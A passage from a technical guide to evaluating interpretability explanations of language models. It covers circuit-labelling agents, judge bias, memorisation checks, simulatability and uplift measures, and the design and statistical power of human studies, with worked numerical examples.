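The published labels may be wrong, so an agent that describes a head correctly could lose points. An earlier paper had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that behaviour. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label could still be reasonable for IOI sentences, but it is too broad as a general description. The published analysis of the Llama-7B circuit labels 40 heads as fetching the right object, but one of them, 14.13, attended most to that object in only 2% of 500 examples.

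The judge can also be too lenient, because it only has to choose the closest of a few descriptions. In one run, the agent said that head 9.9 in the GPT-2 small circuit promotes the name of the person who receives something, which broadly fits the name-mover label. But the agent also said that patching the head doesn't transfer specific names, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' evidence that the head copies the name it attends to. A judge could match this description to the right group and miss the error.

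The score also doesn't reflect how a system reached its answer. The agent tested its ideas on new sentences, including some with companies in place of people and some in which both people act. The one-shot baseline couldn't do this. If both systems write that a head copies the recipient's name, they get the same score, even though only the agent's claim has passed those tests.

### Does the model already know the answer?

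The IOI paper has been public since 2022, so a language model may have learned its findings in training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads in each group by number and described the groups' roles. The list was nearly right, but it wrongly included two extra heads in the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

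This was easy to miss because Claude never said that it recognised the task while analysing the circuit, most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms, and its descriptions did not match perfectly. For the box-tracking task, Claude said that it did not know the published circuit, yet it guessed a broadly similar algorithm. A plausible guess can do well because published circuits tend to perform simple tasks with few likely explanations.

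To see whether the systems were reciting the IOI paper, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results that the systems received:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Suppose a head's projection gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to "lamp", leaving "Mary" near zero. With α = 0.5, both words get about 0.45. With α = 0.8, "Mary" gets 0.18 and "lamp" gets 0.72.

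Up to α = 0.7, both systems matched the published roles about as well as before. Above that, their scores fell substantially. A system that ignored the experiments and recited the paper would have kept its score, so memory alone can't explain the results. At lower noise levels, the scores may have held steady because the systems recovered the real pattern, since "Mary" would still stand out over many prompts if the shuffled value landed on a different word each time. The systems may also have needed only a weak hint to recall the right answer. We therefore can't tell from this test how well either system would do on a circuit it had never read about.

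### Swap the heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published answer. Both systems sort the heads into groups that supposedly share a function. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. To measure this:

1. Take two heads and exchange the weights that determine where each one attends. Measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when nothing changes.
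2. Restore those weights, exchange the ones that determine what each head writes, and measure the change again.
3. Average the two results to get the distance between the heads.
4. Repeat this for every pair of heads in the circuit, using 40 prompts.
5. For each head, calculate a silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b). Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group.
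6. Average the scores over all the heads.

For example, a head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.3 from the nearest other group scores (0.3 − 0.1)/0.3, or about 0.67. If the distances are the other way round, it scores −0.67 and probably belongs in the other group. These were the scores for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Grouping | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Published by experts | 0.21 | – |
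| Agent | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| One-shot baseline | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Random | −0.28 | – |

The expert grouping scored much higher than the random ones, so the measure at least partly reflects function. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published IOI groups. But score and agreement were almost unrelated for IOI in Pythia-160M, and even the expert grouping scored only 0.02 on the Colored Objects task.

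The random groupings may also be too easy to beat. The two systems grouped heads separately at each token position, so they could not mistakenly group an S-inhibition head, which acts at the last token, with an induction head, which acts earlier. The random groupings apparently did not have this restriction. Shuffling heads only within each position would be a fairer comparison.

The measure doesn't test the descriptions. Two systems that grouped the heads in the same way would get the same score even if one said that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention and the other said that they directly suppress the subject's name. Two heads that barely affect the output would also seem interchangeable, whatever they compute. And two heads in different layers may do the same job but fail the swap, because each one's weights suit the information available in its own layer. Haklay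 and colleagues used the measure only for attention heads and call it a proof of concept.

### Start from the weights

WeightLens and CircuitLens, two methods from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, leave the language model less to work out by using the connections between features as well as their activations.

Both rely on transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLP layers that Paulo and Belrose used in their rewriting test. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to use transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. The direct influence of one feature on a later one is a product of two numbers:

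influence = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The activation depends on the text, but the strength of the connection comes from the weights and is the same for every text. If the activation is 3 and the strength is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 1.5.

WeightLens builds a list of candidate words by finding words and earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature under study. It then runs each word through the model on its own and keeps those that activate the feature. The method doesn't need a dataset or a language model to write the description, but it works only for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. It produced descriptions for 59% of the features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2 2B and 25% in Llama-3.2 1B.

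Even then, a description may be incomplete. One Gemma feature responds to the word "receptor" and to code for drawing plots. Its weights connect it to words such as "plots", but those words don't activate it on their own, so WeightLens drops them and misses the feature's response to code.

CircuitLens helps explain features that depend on context. It still collects texts that activate the feature, then traces which earlier words contributed to the activation and which output words the feature affected. It hides the other words, groups the texts by the components that contributed to the activation, and has a language model describe each group. For example, one feature activates on words such as "on", but it mainly makes the model produce phrases such as "the basis of".

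Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that WeightLens generally matched or beat activation-based methods at describing what activates a feature. It did worse on whether the feature activates only on inputs that fit the description. All the methods, including CircuitLens, scored poorly on the feature's effect on the output. The researchers suggest this is partly because other features compensate when only one is changed.

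Language models still do much of the judging in these tests. The weights also belong to the transcoder, not the original MLP layer, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* warns that a transcoder may use shortcuts that the original layer doesn't. Researchers therefore need to test a promising description by intervening on the original model.

### Choose the answer key, the judge and the baselines

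Circuits built from known programs are the best answer key for measuring how often an agent is right. Researchers should also test the agent on at least one natural circuit, because Gemini's results show how differently an agent can perform on one. Before using a published circuit, they should ask the model about it without providing any results. If the model can list the heads, its score on that circuit is weak evidence that it can analyse a new one. Renumbering the heads would make it harder for the model to recite the answer, although it might still recognise the task. When an agent disagrees with a published label, researchers should repeat the relevant experiment before marking the agent wrong.

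A judge should check each claim in a description separately, so that a correct general role doesn't hide a false detail. People should also score a sample without knowing which model wrote each explanation. In Khan and colleagues' sample, the language-model judges agreed well with people on descriptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76) and task summaries (0.80). They agreed much less on whether a test plan was sound (0.44), and two human raters agreed even less with each other (0.37). People therefore need to discuss test plans rather than rely on a single rating.

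It also helps to use a judge from a different company than the agent's model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each scored their own task summaries slightly higher than the other judge did, though this didn't change the ranking. Barez and colleagues describe an idea, from a separate 2026 work by Barez, of using agents to catch other agents' misleading explanations. People would have to check those agents against a human-scored sample too.

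The baselines should include the simplest ways to get a good score. For tags, this means guessing from the type of component. For descriptions and task summaries, the same language model should write them with only the input–output examples, then with a fixed set of results, and then with shuffled results. The agent's contribution is the difference between its score and the best baseline score. Scores vary between runs, so the comparison needs several runs. This is affordable for small circuits, since running HyVE with Claude on all 84 circuits cost about $148, or $1.76 per circuit.

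For each component, the agent's report should list the hypothesis, the intervention, whether the code ran, and the result. If no test ran successfully, the agent should mark the entry "untested".

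## Test whether the explanation predicts the model

Even if a judge marks every entry in an agent's report as correct, a reader may still be unable to predict what the model will do next. Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs. We can test it without knowing the true mechanism, by running the model and comparing its outputs with the predictions.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether it seems convincing) and its utility (whether it helps someone reach a goal). Predicting what the model will do is one such goal, and faithfulness doesn't guarantee it. Sun found that highlighting important words in a prompt can score well on faithfulness and still be a poor guide to whether the model used the context it was given.

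### The same predictor, with and without the explanation

In the counterfactual form of the test, a reader sees an explanation of the model's answer to one input and predicts the model's answer to an altered input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect "yes" for starfish. If the model answers "no", its explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which proposed this form of the test, requires explanations to be general, meaning that they apply to inputs other than the one explained, and precise, meaning that the predictions people draw from them are right. Both papers study explanations that models write about themselves,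 but the same test works for a circuit with a role table.

A high score means little if the reader could have predicted the model's answers without the explanation, so the useful measure is again the uplift, or how much the explanation improves the same reader's accuracy.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures this in two phases. The predictor first receives the original input, the model's answer to it and the altered input. In the second phase, it also receives the explanation. Since the original answer appears in both phases, an explanation gets no credit for merely repeating it.

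Answers can also leak through the explanation or the test inputs. Whoever writes the explanation should not have seen the model's answers on the held-out inputs, and those inputs should differ from the examples in the explanation by more than a word or two. A useful control is to give the predictor an explanation of an unrelated behaviour, matched in length and style. If that raises accuracy too, some of the real explanation's gain comes from longer prompts or more careful thought.

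Suppose a predictor guesses the model's answers on 200 held-out inputs (the numbers are invented). It gets 132 right without the explanation and 148 with it, so the uplift is 74% − 66% = 8 percentage points. The explanation corrected 24 guesses and spoiled 8. The standard error of the difference is

√(24 + 8 − 16²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points. If an unrelated explanation brings accuracy to 69%, only 5 of the 8 points come from what the explanation says about this behaviour.

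The choice of inputs limits how much uplift is possible. On ordinary IOI sentences, someone who always guesses that the model will choose the right name can gain at most 0.7 points from any explanation. On sentences that repeat both names, they can gain up to 23.4 points. But the three-step account shows only that the model may get these sentences wrong, not which ones, so it might not increase the number of correct guesses. It would help someone who predicts with probabilities, because they could be less confident that the model will be right on these sentences.

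Nobody could predict a long free-text output, such as a summary, word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* points out that an explanation is still useful if it narrows the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony. A tester can therefore ask whether the output will have a particular property.

### Three tools that read activations

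*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds questions like this from behaviour that language models showed, mostly in real conversations. In its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an agent looks for an unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in ways that might affect it, and counts how often the behaviour occurs in 30 responses before and after each edit.

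In one case, a user asked Gemma-3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b.

CHIVE turns each edit into a claim that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts the claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15, and drops anything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The gap between the thresholds is needed because rates measured from 30 responses are noisy. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims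 come from edits that the agent had thought promising, so a predictor can't reject them as implausible.

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation and the claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In separate runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
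- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a chosen token, with a label for each.

Karvonen and colleagues scored predictors by AUROC, here the chance that a predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, no tool helped any of the three predictors they tried:

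| Predictor sees | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

They also found no uplift on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight. Some of these researchers helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

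The predictors did use what they read. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of the others, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. Overall accuracy fell by about two points.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. They counted this only for the natural-language autoencoder. Its outputs stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only three (0.6%) of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

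The autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus in one case and helped it in another. In the first, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared once, as the default value for a different function. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing it did matter. In the second case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. Opus therefore thought a reminder about replying in natural language probably wouldn't change the recommendation, and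 it didn't.

The predictors could read the target model's internals but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor that can intervene could more or less run the experiment it is supposed to predict. They also did not test circuits or methods that analyse weights, and they say that such access may be what is missing. Their result is strong evidence about three ways of reading activations, but it is little evidence about an explanation whose claims about what components do have already survived interventions.

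A tool that only suggests hypotheses, which people then test by other means, still needs a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

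### Planted rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) included circuit tracing in *Pando*, and they knew the right explanation in advance because they had planted it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B, each to answer yes or no according to its own hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on ten fields, such as colour, price and miles per gallon. The tree uses one to four of these fields. For example, a two-field tree might accept black cars under $30,000 and white cars above that price.

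A third of the models learned to follow each answer with a true reason, taken from the real rule. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a rule about entirely different fields, and the rest learned to give no reason. This design guards against what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If people could learn the rule by asking the model, a tool that inspects the model's internals may look useful only because nobody in the baseline group asked.

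They also prove a limit on uplift. A tool's output can raise the accuracy of the best possible predictor by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the output adds about the model's answer beyond the examples, the model's own explanation and the new input. If I = 0.005, the limit is √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If I = 0, there can be no uplift.

For each model, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one method, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 unseen inputs. These are the average percentages of correct predictions, by what the models had learned to say about themselves:

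| GPT-5.1 sees | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| + the model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| + gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| + relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| + sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| + circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradient attribution measures how strongly a small change to the words of each field would shift the model between yes and no. Relevance patching refines the same calculation and, despite its name, does not insert activations from another run. These two methods added about 3 to 5 points when the models gave no reasons or false ones, but asking the models worked best when they gave true reasons.

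Zhong and colleagues say the other methods stayed within about one point of the examples-only baseline. Circuit tracing did not help, and in two of the three conditions it scored 1.7 and 2.3 points below the baseline, though the margins of error are large enough that the difference may be noise.

Identifying the fields that matter turned out to be much easier than finding the rule. Without reasons from the model, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, but accuracy on new inputs rose by only 4.7 points. The F1 score penalises both missing and extra fields. Someone who knows the four fields that a tree uses still has to find most of the rule, because the tree has 15 splits and the thresholds can differ from branch to branch.

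To see why some methods failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each method gave to five fields in 80 of the car models. They distinguish representing the task from computing the decision. A method that picks up the task representation gives "colour" a similar score in every model, because the colour is always in the prompt, while one that tracks the decision gives it a high score only in models whose rule uses colour. Whether the rule used the field accounted for 55.5% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19.0% for plain gradients, and 2.3% for the logit lens, which projects intermediate states onto the vocabulary. The identity of the field accounted for 46.8% of the variation in the logit lens scores.

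That analysis left out circuit tracing, so we don't know whether circuit tracing failed for the same reason. Part of the problem may be how the traces were presented. They were so long that the researchers kept only features related to the ten fields and cut the result to about 200,000 tokens. The researchers also used public transcoders made for the original Gemma, which may miss whatever the fine-tuning added. Nobody had worked out what the components in the traces do, so GPT-5.1 received something close to a raw attribution graph and had to produce the explanation itself.

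The setting is also artificial because the models are small, the rules are short and each field has a name in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure in such favourable conditions is a bad sign for harder ones. That seems fair for methods meant to reveal which inputs drive a decision, but less clearly so for methods designed to find features that have no name in the prompt.

### When a tested mechanism does predict

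*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether Llama-3 8B Instruct will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. The predictions use algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed and checked with interchange interventions. In one IOI test, using names from another language lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%.

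Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this on IOI:

1. On familiar sentences, use distributed alignment search to locate the state that holds the position of the right name, first or second.
2. Run the model on the unfamiliar sentence and save that state.
3. Insert it into runs on several familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly. If the state means "first", the model should now output the first name in each of them.
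4. Score the unfamiliar sentence by how reliably this happens.

Suppose the state comes from a sentence whose correct answer is the first name. If the model then outputs the first name in nine of ten familiar sentences, the score is 0.9, and its original answer is probably right. If it outputs the first name in only four, the model probably never computed the position, and its original answer may well be wrong.

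On sentences with foreign names, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method for eight of the ten kinds of change tested across five tasks. A comparison of ordinary probes suggests that the location of the variable matters. On the foreign names, a probe of the located state scored 0.806, compared with 0.541 for a probe of the remaining activations.

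The advantage shrinks when the explanation covers only part of the task. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Huang and colleagues had an explanation of how the model handles the answer format, but not of how it handles law or algebra. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's confidence did slightly better than their method (0.810 against 0.785).

States with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions, but this pattern did not hold when that accuracy was close to 1. Some states in early layers had very high intervention accuracy but still predicted poorly, perhaps because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Testing predictions can therefore help distinguish between explanations with similar intervention accuracy.

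These results don't contradict CHIVE or Pando. Huang and colleagues had a tested algorithm, while the other predictors had raw readings, and they could patch, which CHIVE forbids. Their task was also easier, because their method runs the model on the new input and then judges whether the answer is correct, rather than predicting the output. A formula turns the mechanism into a score, with no reader involved. The results show that a well-tested mechanism carries information about unfamiliar inputs. It is still unknown whether a person or an agent who reads a description of that mechanism would predict any better.

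### What a failed prediction counts against

When an explanation doesn't improve predictions of the model's behavior, the explanation may be wrong, the predictor may have used it badly, or the test may have been unable to show a benefit.

A drop in accuracy is sometimes clearly the predictor's fault. Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it could use the natural-language autoencoder, while the other two predictors' scores barely changed. An ideal predictor can ignore useless information, so extra information can't lower its expected accuracy. Gemini therefore gave the autoencoder's descriptions too much weight, whatever their quality.

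In Pando, a program given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree searched for trees consistent with the examples and took a vote among them. For models that gave no reasons, it scored 77.1%, against 75.0% for GPT-5.1 working from the same examples. For models that gave false reasons, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as GPT-5.1 with relevance patching. Some of a tool's uplift may therefore come from making up for a predictor's poor use of the evidence it already has. The uplift also depends on the amount of evidence. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points for models that gave no reasons or false ones.

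The best way to check the test itself is to give the predictor an explanation known to be true. If that gives no uplift, the test couldn't have shown any. In Pando, the models' true reasons raised accuracy by 8.8 points, so the inputs and the predictor could show a benefit. Circuit tracing's poor result therefore came from its output or from how the researchers presented it. CHIVE has no such control, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the highest achievable score.

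Whether a failure counts against a claim also depends on how the claim is written. Any failure counts against "This explanation helps people predict the model", whichever part failed, because an explanation that readers can't use doesn't help them. A failure counts against "These heads implement this algorithm" only if the algorithm makes a definite prediction and the model does something else. An explanation that makes no prediction about the test inputs has not failed on them, though it may be too narrow to be worth much.

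Successful predictions are ambiguous too, because a wrong explanation can produce them. GPT-5 mistakenly described the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the repeated name, but that description leads a reader to predict "Mary", just as the original analysis does. It could greatly improve a reader's predictions on ordinary sentences and still be wrong about what those heads do. Claims about a component's role still have to be tested with interventions.

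### Agents as stand-ins for readers

CHIVE and Pando both used language models as the readers, which makes it practical to collect thousands of predictions. It also allows a cleaner comparison than most studies with people, because an agent can attempt the same question with and without the explanation and not remember the first attempt during the second.

But uplift depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and an agent is an unusual reader. Opus reached an AUROC of 0.81 from the conversation alone, which leaves less room for uplift than there might be with someone who knows little about language models. It can also read 200,000 tokens of circuit traces, which no person would. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions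 that were often wrong. A paper should therefore name the predictor next to the uplift score.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested explanations with both human users and language-model judges, which is safer when the claim is about people. If testing every version of an explanation with people is too expensive, agents can screen the candidates first, as long as the researchers include a true explanation among them. If the true explanation doesn't help an agent predict the model, that agent's results for the other candidates are unreliable.

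## Run a study with people

If researchers claim that an explanation helps people, they have to test it on people. They can measure uplift the same way as with agents. But people get tired, improve with practice and remember earlier questions, so the study needs more safeguards.

### Set up a fair comparison

Participants should resemble the people the claim is about. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference between experts and lay people at predicting what activates part of an image classifier, but that task only involves comparing pictures. Someone who has never heard of an attention head will learn little from a table of attention heads, so a study of circuits needs participants with some training, or enough time to train them.

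Participants also shouldn't be able to predict the model by doing its task themselves. If a model judges 90% of film reviews correctly, anyone who can read a review will predict its answer about 90% of the time, so an explanation can't improve their predictions much. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore chose test inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which meant that someone who always gave the correct answer would predict the model only 50% of the time.

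The control condition should include the same examples and model outputs, without the explanation. Otherwise the explanation gets credit for what people learned from the examples. In one of Hase and Bansal's tests, each participant studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. The participant then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The explained examples never appeared in the test, so an explanation couldn't give away an answer.

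Everyone in that test saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and assign each participant to only one condition. They also include a sham explanation, a map that highlights eye-catching parts of an image without using the model, to check whether people are just looking more carefully.

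The main score should be how accurately participants predict the model's real outputs, because their satisfaction with the explanations is a poor substitute. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed "why the system thought what it did", and found no evidence that the ratings predicted accuracy. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Fluent writing doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, rewriting explanations more fluently did not reliably help a language model predict another model's answers.

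Time and confidence are worth recording too. If the explanation group spends twice as long on each question, the extra thought may account for the uplift. Confidence can show that an explanation has made people surer without making them more accurate. It is easiest to score if participants give a probability that their prediction is right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always says 90% but is right 60% of the time scores

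0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose people predict the model correctly 60% of the time without the explanation, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is roughly

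n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two choices. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353. Smaller effects cost much more. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 judgements per group.

These numbers assume that each judgement comes from a different person. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people are better at the task than others, so 20 answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of 20 people. To correct for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are. If ρ is 0.1 (an assumption that a pilot study should check), the requirements are:

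| Answers per person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 671 | 68 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 40 | 1,730 | 44 |

Going from one question to ten greatly reduces the number of people needed, but going from 20 to 40 saves only eight people per group and makes the session twice as long. With this value of ρ, the study would need at least about 35 people, however many questions it used.

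Questions differ too. If everyone answers the same 20 questions, recruiting more people will not show whether the explanation helps on others. It is better to draw each person's questions from a larger pool. Hase and Bansal accounted for variation among both people and questions by repeatedly resampling both when they calculated margins of error.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) calculated how many units and people they needed to compare how well people understood the units (output channels) of different image classifiers. They decided that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and calculated from a pilot study that they needed about 86 units per model. They wanted 30 answers per unit, to keep the error for each unit to about 10 points, and thought one person could manage 40 questions.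 They chose 84 units so that the numbers would divide evenly, which gave 84 × 30 / 40 = 63 people per model.

They had to recruit far more than that. They collected 133,310 responses online, but 57,310 failed their quality checks, which excluded people who answered too quickly, missed obvious questions or took part more than once. Researchers should write exclusion rules before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose rules that favour the explanation.

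### What the studies before 2025 found

The main controlled studies predate 2025 and tested explanations of image classifiers and small text models. They are outdated for current models, but their mixed results show why no method should be presumed helpful.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation by collecting 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that judged film reviews and one that used census data to guess whether a person earned over $50,000. LIME, which lists the features that most affect a model's prediction, raised the students' accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points (plus or minus 8.8). Showing students a similar example that the model had stored raised their accuracy by 9.5 points (plus or minus 8.6) when they had to predict the effect of editing an input.

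Those were the only clear improvements among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one at the 5% level. The margins of error were wide enough that the other methods could have had real benefits the study didn't detect. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four methods, but it improved accuracy by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on the census data, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

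Whether an explanation helps people can depend on the task. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people tried to predict text classifiers' outputs and to edit reviews to lower the classifiers' confidence. None of the explanations helped with prediction, but some helped with editing, including the list of word weights for a simple linear classifier.

Borowski and colleagues came closer to asking what a component does. They showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a feature map, one part of an image classifier, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. In the first experiment, with ten participants, people were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the feature map. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With no examples, they were close to the 50% expected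 from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again worked better.

If Borowski and colleagues had compared the synthetic images only with a condition that showed no examples, the method would have looked successful. The simpler explanation worked better, which is a good reason to include one in any study.

Zimmermann and colleagues extended this test to nine image classifiers and more than 1,900 people. With photographs as examples, participants scored around 80% for every model, and the newest models were no easier to understand than the oldest. Those scores came from an easy version of the test, in which one of the two new images was among the most activating in the dataset and the other was among the least. When they used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it dropped almost to chance.

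So participants could recognise the extremes but had a limited understanding of how a unit behaved in general. A feature label written from the texts that activate the feature most could easily lead to the same problem, so a study of such labels should include texts that activate the feature only moderately.

Colin and colleagues had 1,150 participants and tested six methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by looking at the background. Another involved two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart, and the last involved two kinds of fox that the classifier often confused. People trained on 15 images in three sessions, with a short test after each session. They saw no explanations during the tests. Averaged over the three tests, accuracy was:

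| Task | No explanation | Sham | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The last column makes the methods look somewhat better than they are because it shows the best method, chosen after the results were known, and that was a different method for the huskies than for the leaves. Even so, the 21-point gain on the huskies is large, and the sham explanation did not reproduce it. No explanation helped on the foxes.

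Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its score on a standard faithfulness measure, which removes the highlighted pixels and checks how far the classifier's score drops. More faithful methods were not more useful to people, and there were signs of the opposite. (This is a different measure from circuit faithfulness, but it relies on the same idea of ablating parts and watching the output.)

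Their explanation for the foxes is that highlighting shows people where to look but not what the classifier responds to there. That is enough if the classifier responds to the snow behind the animal. But if it responds to the ears, and both foxes have similar ears, people still don't know which property of the ears matters. Consistent with this, highlighting was less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A list of attention heads has the same limitation. These experiments didn't test whether role claims help where the list doesn't, though it's reasonable to expect that they would.

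### People and language-model judges on the same task

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) compares people with language-model judges. Both predicted a model's yes/no answers to altered questions, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The 28 human participants, all students, saw only explanations by GPT-4.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Even with 700 independent answers in each phase, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so this is weak evidence of any benefit. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because everyone saw the explanations in the second phase. Yet average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. I would worry about explanations in a deployed product that raised confidence this much without clearly improving accuracy.

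The judges seemed to benefit much more. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by making it answer more often.

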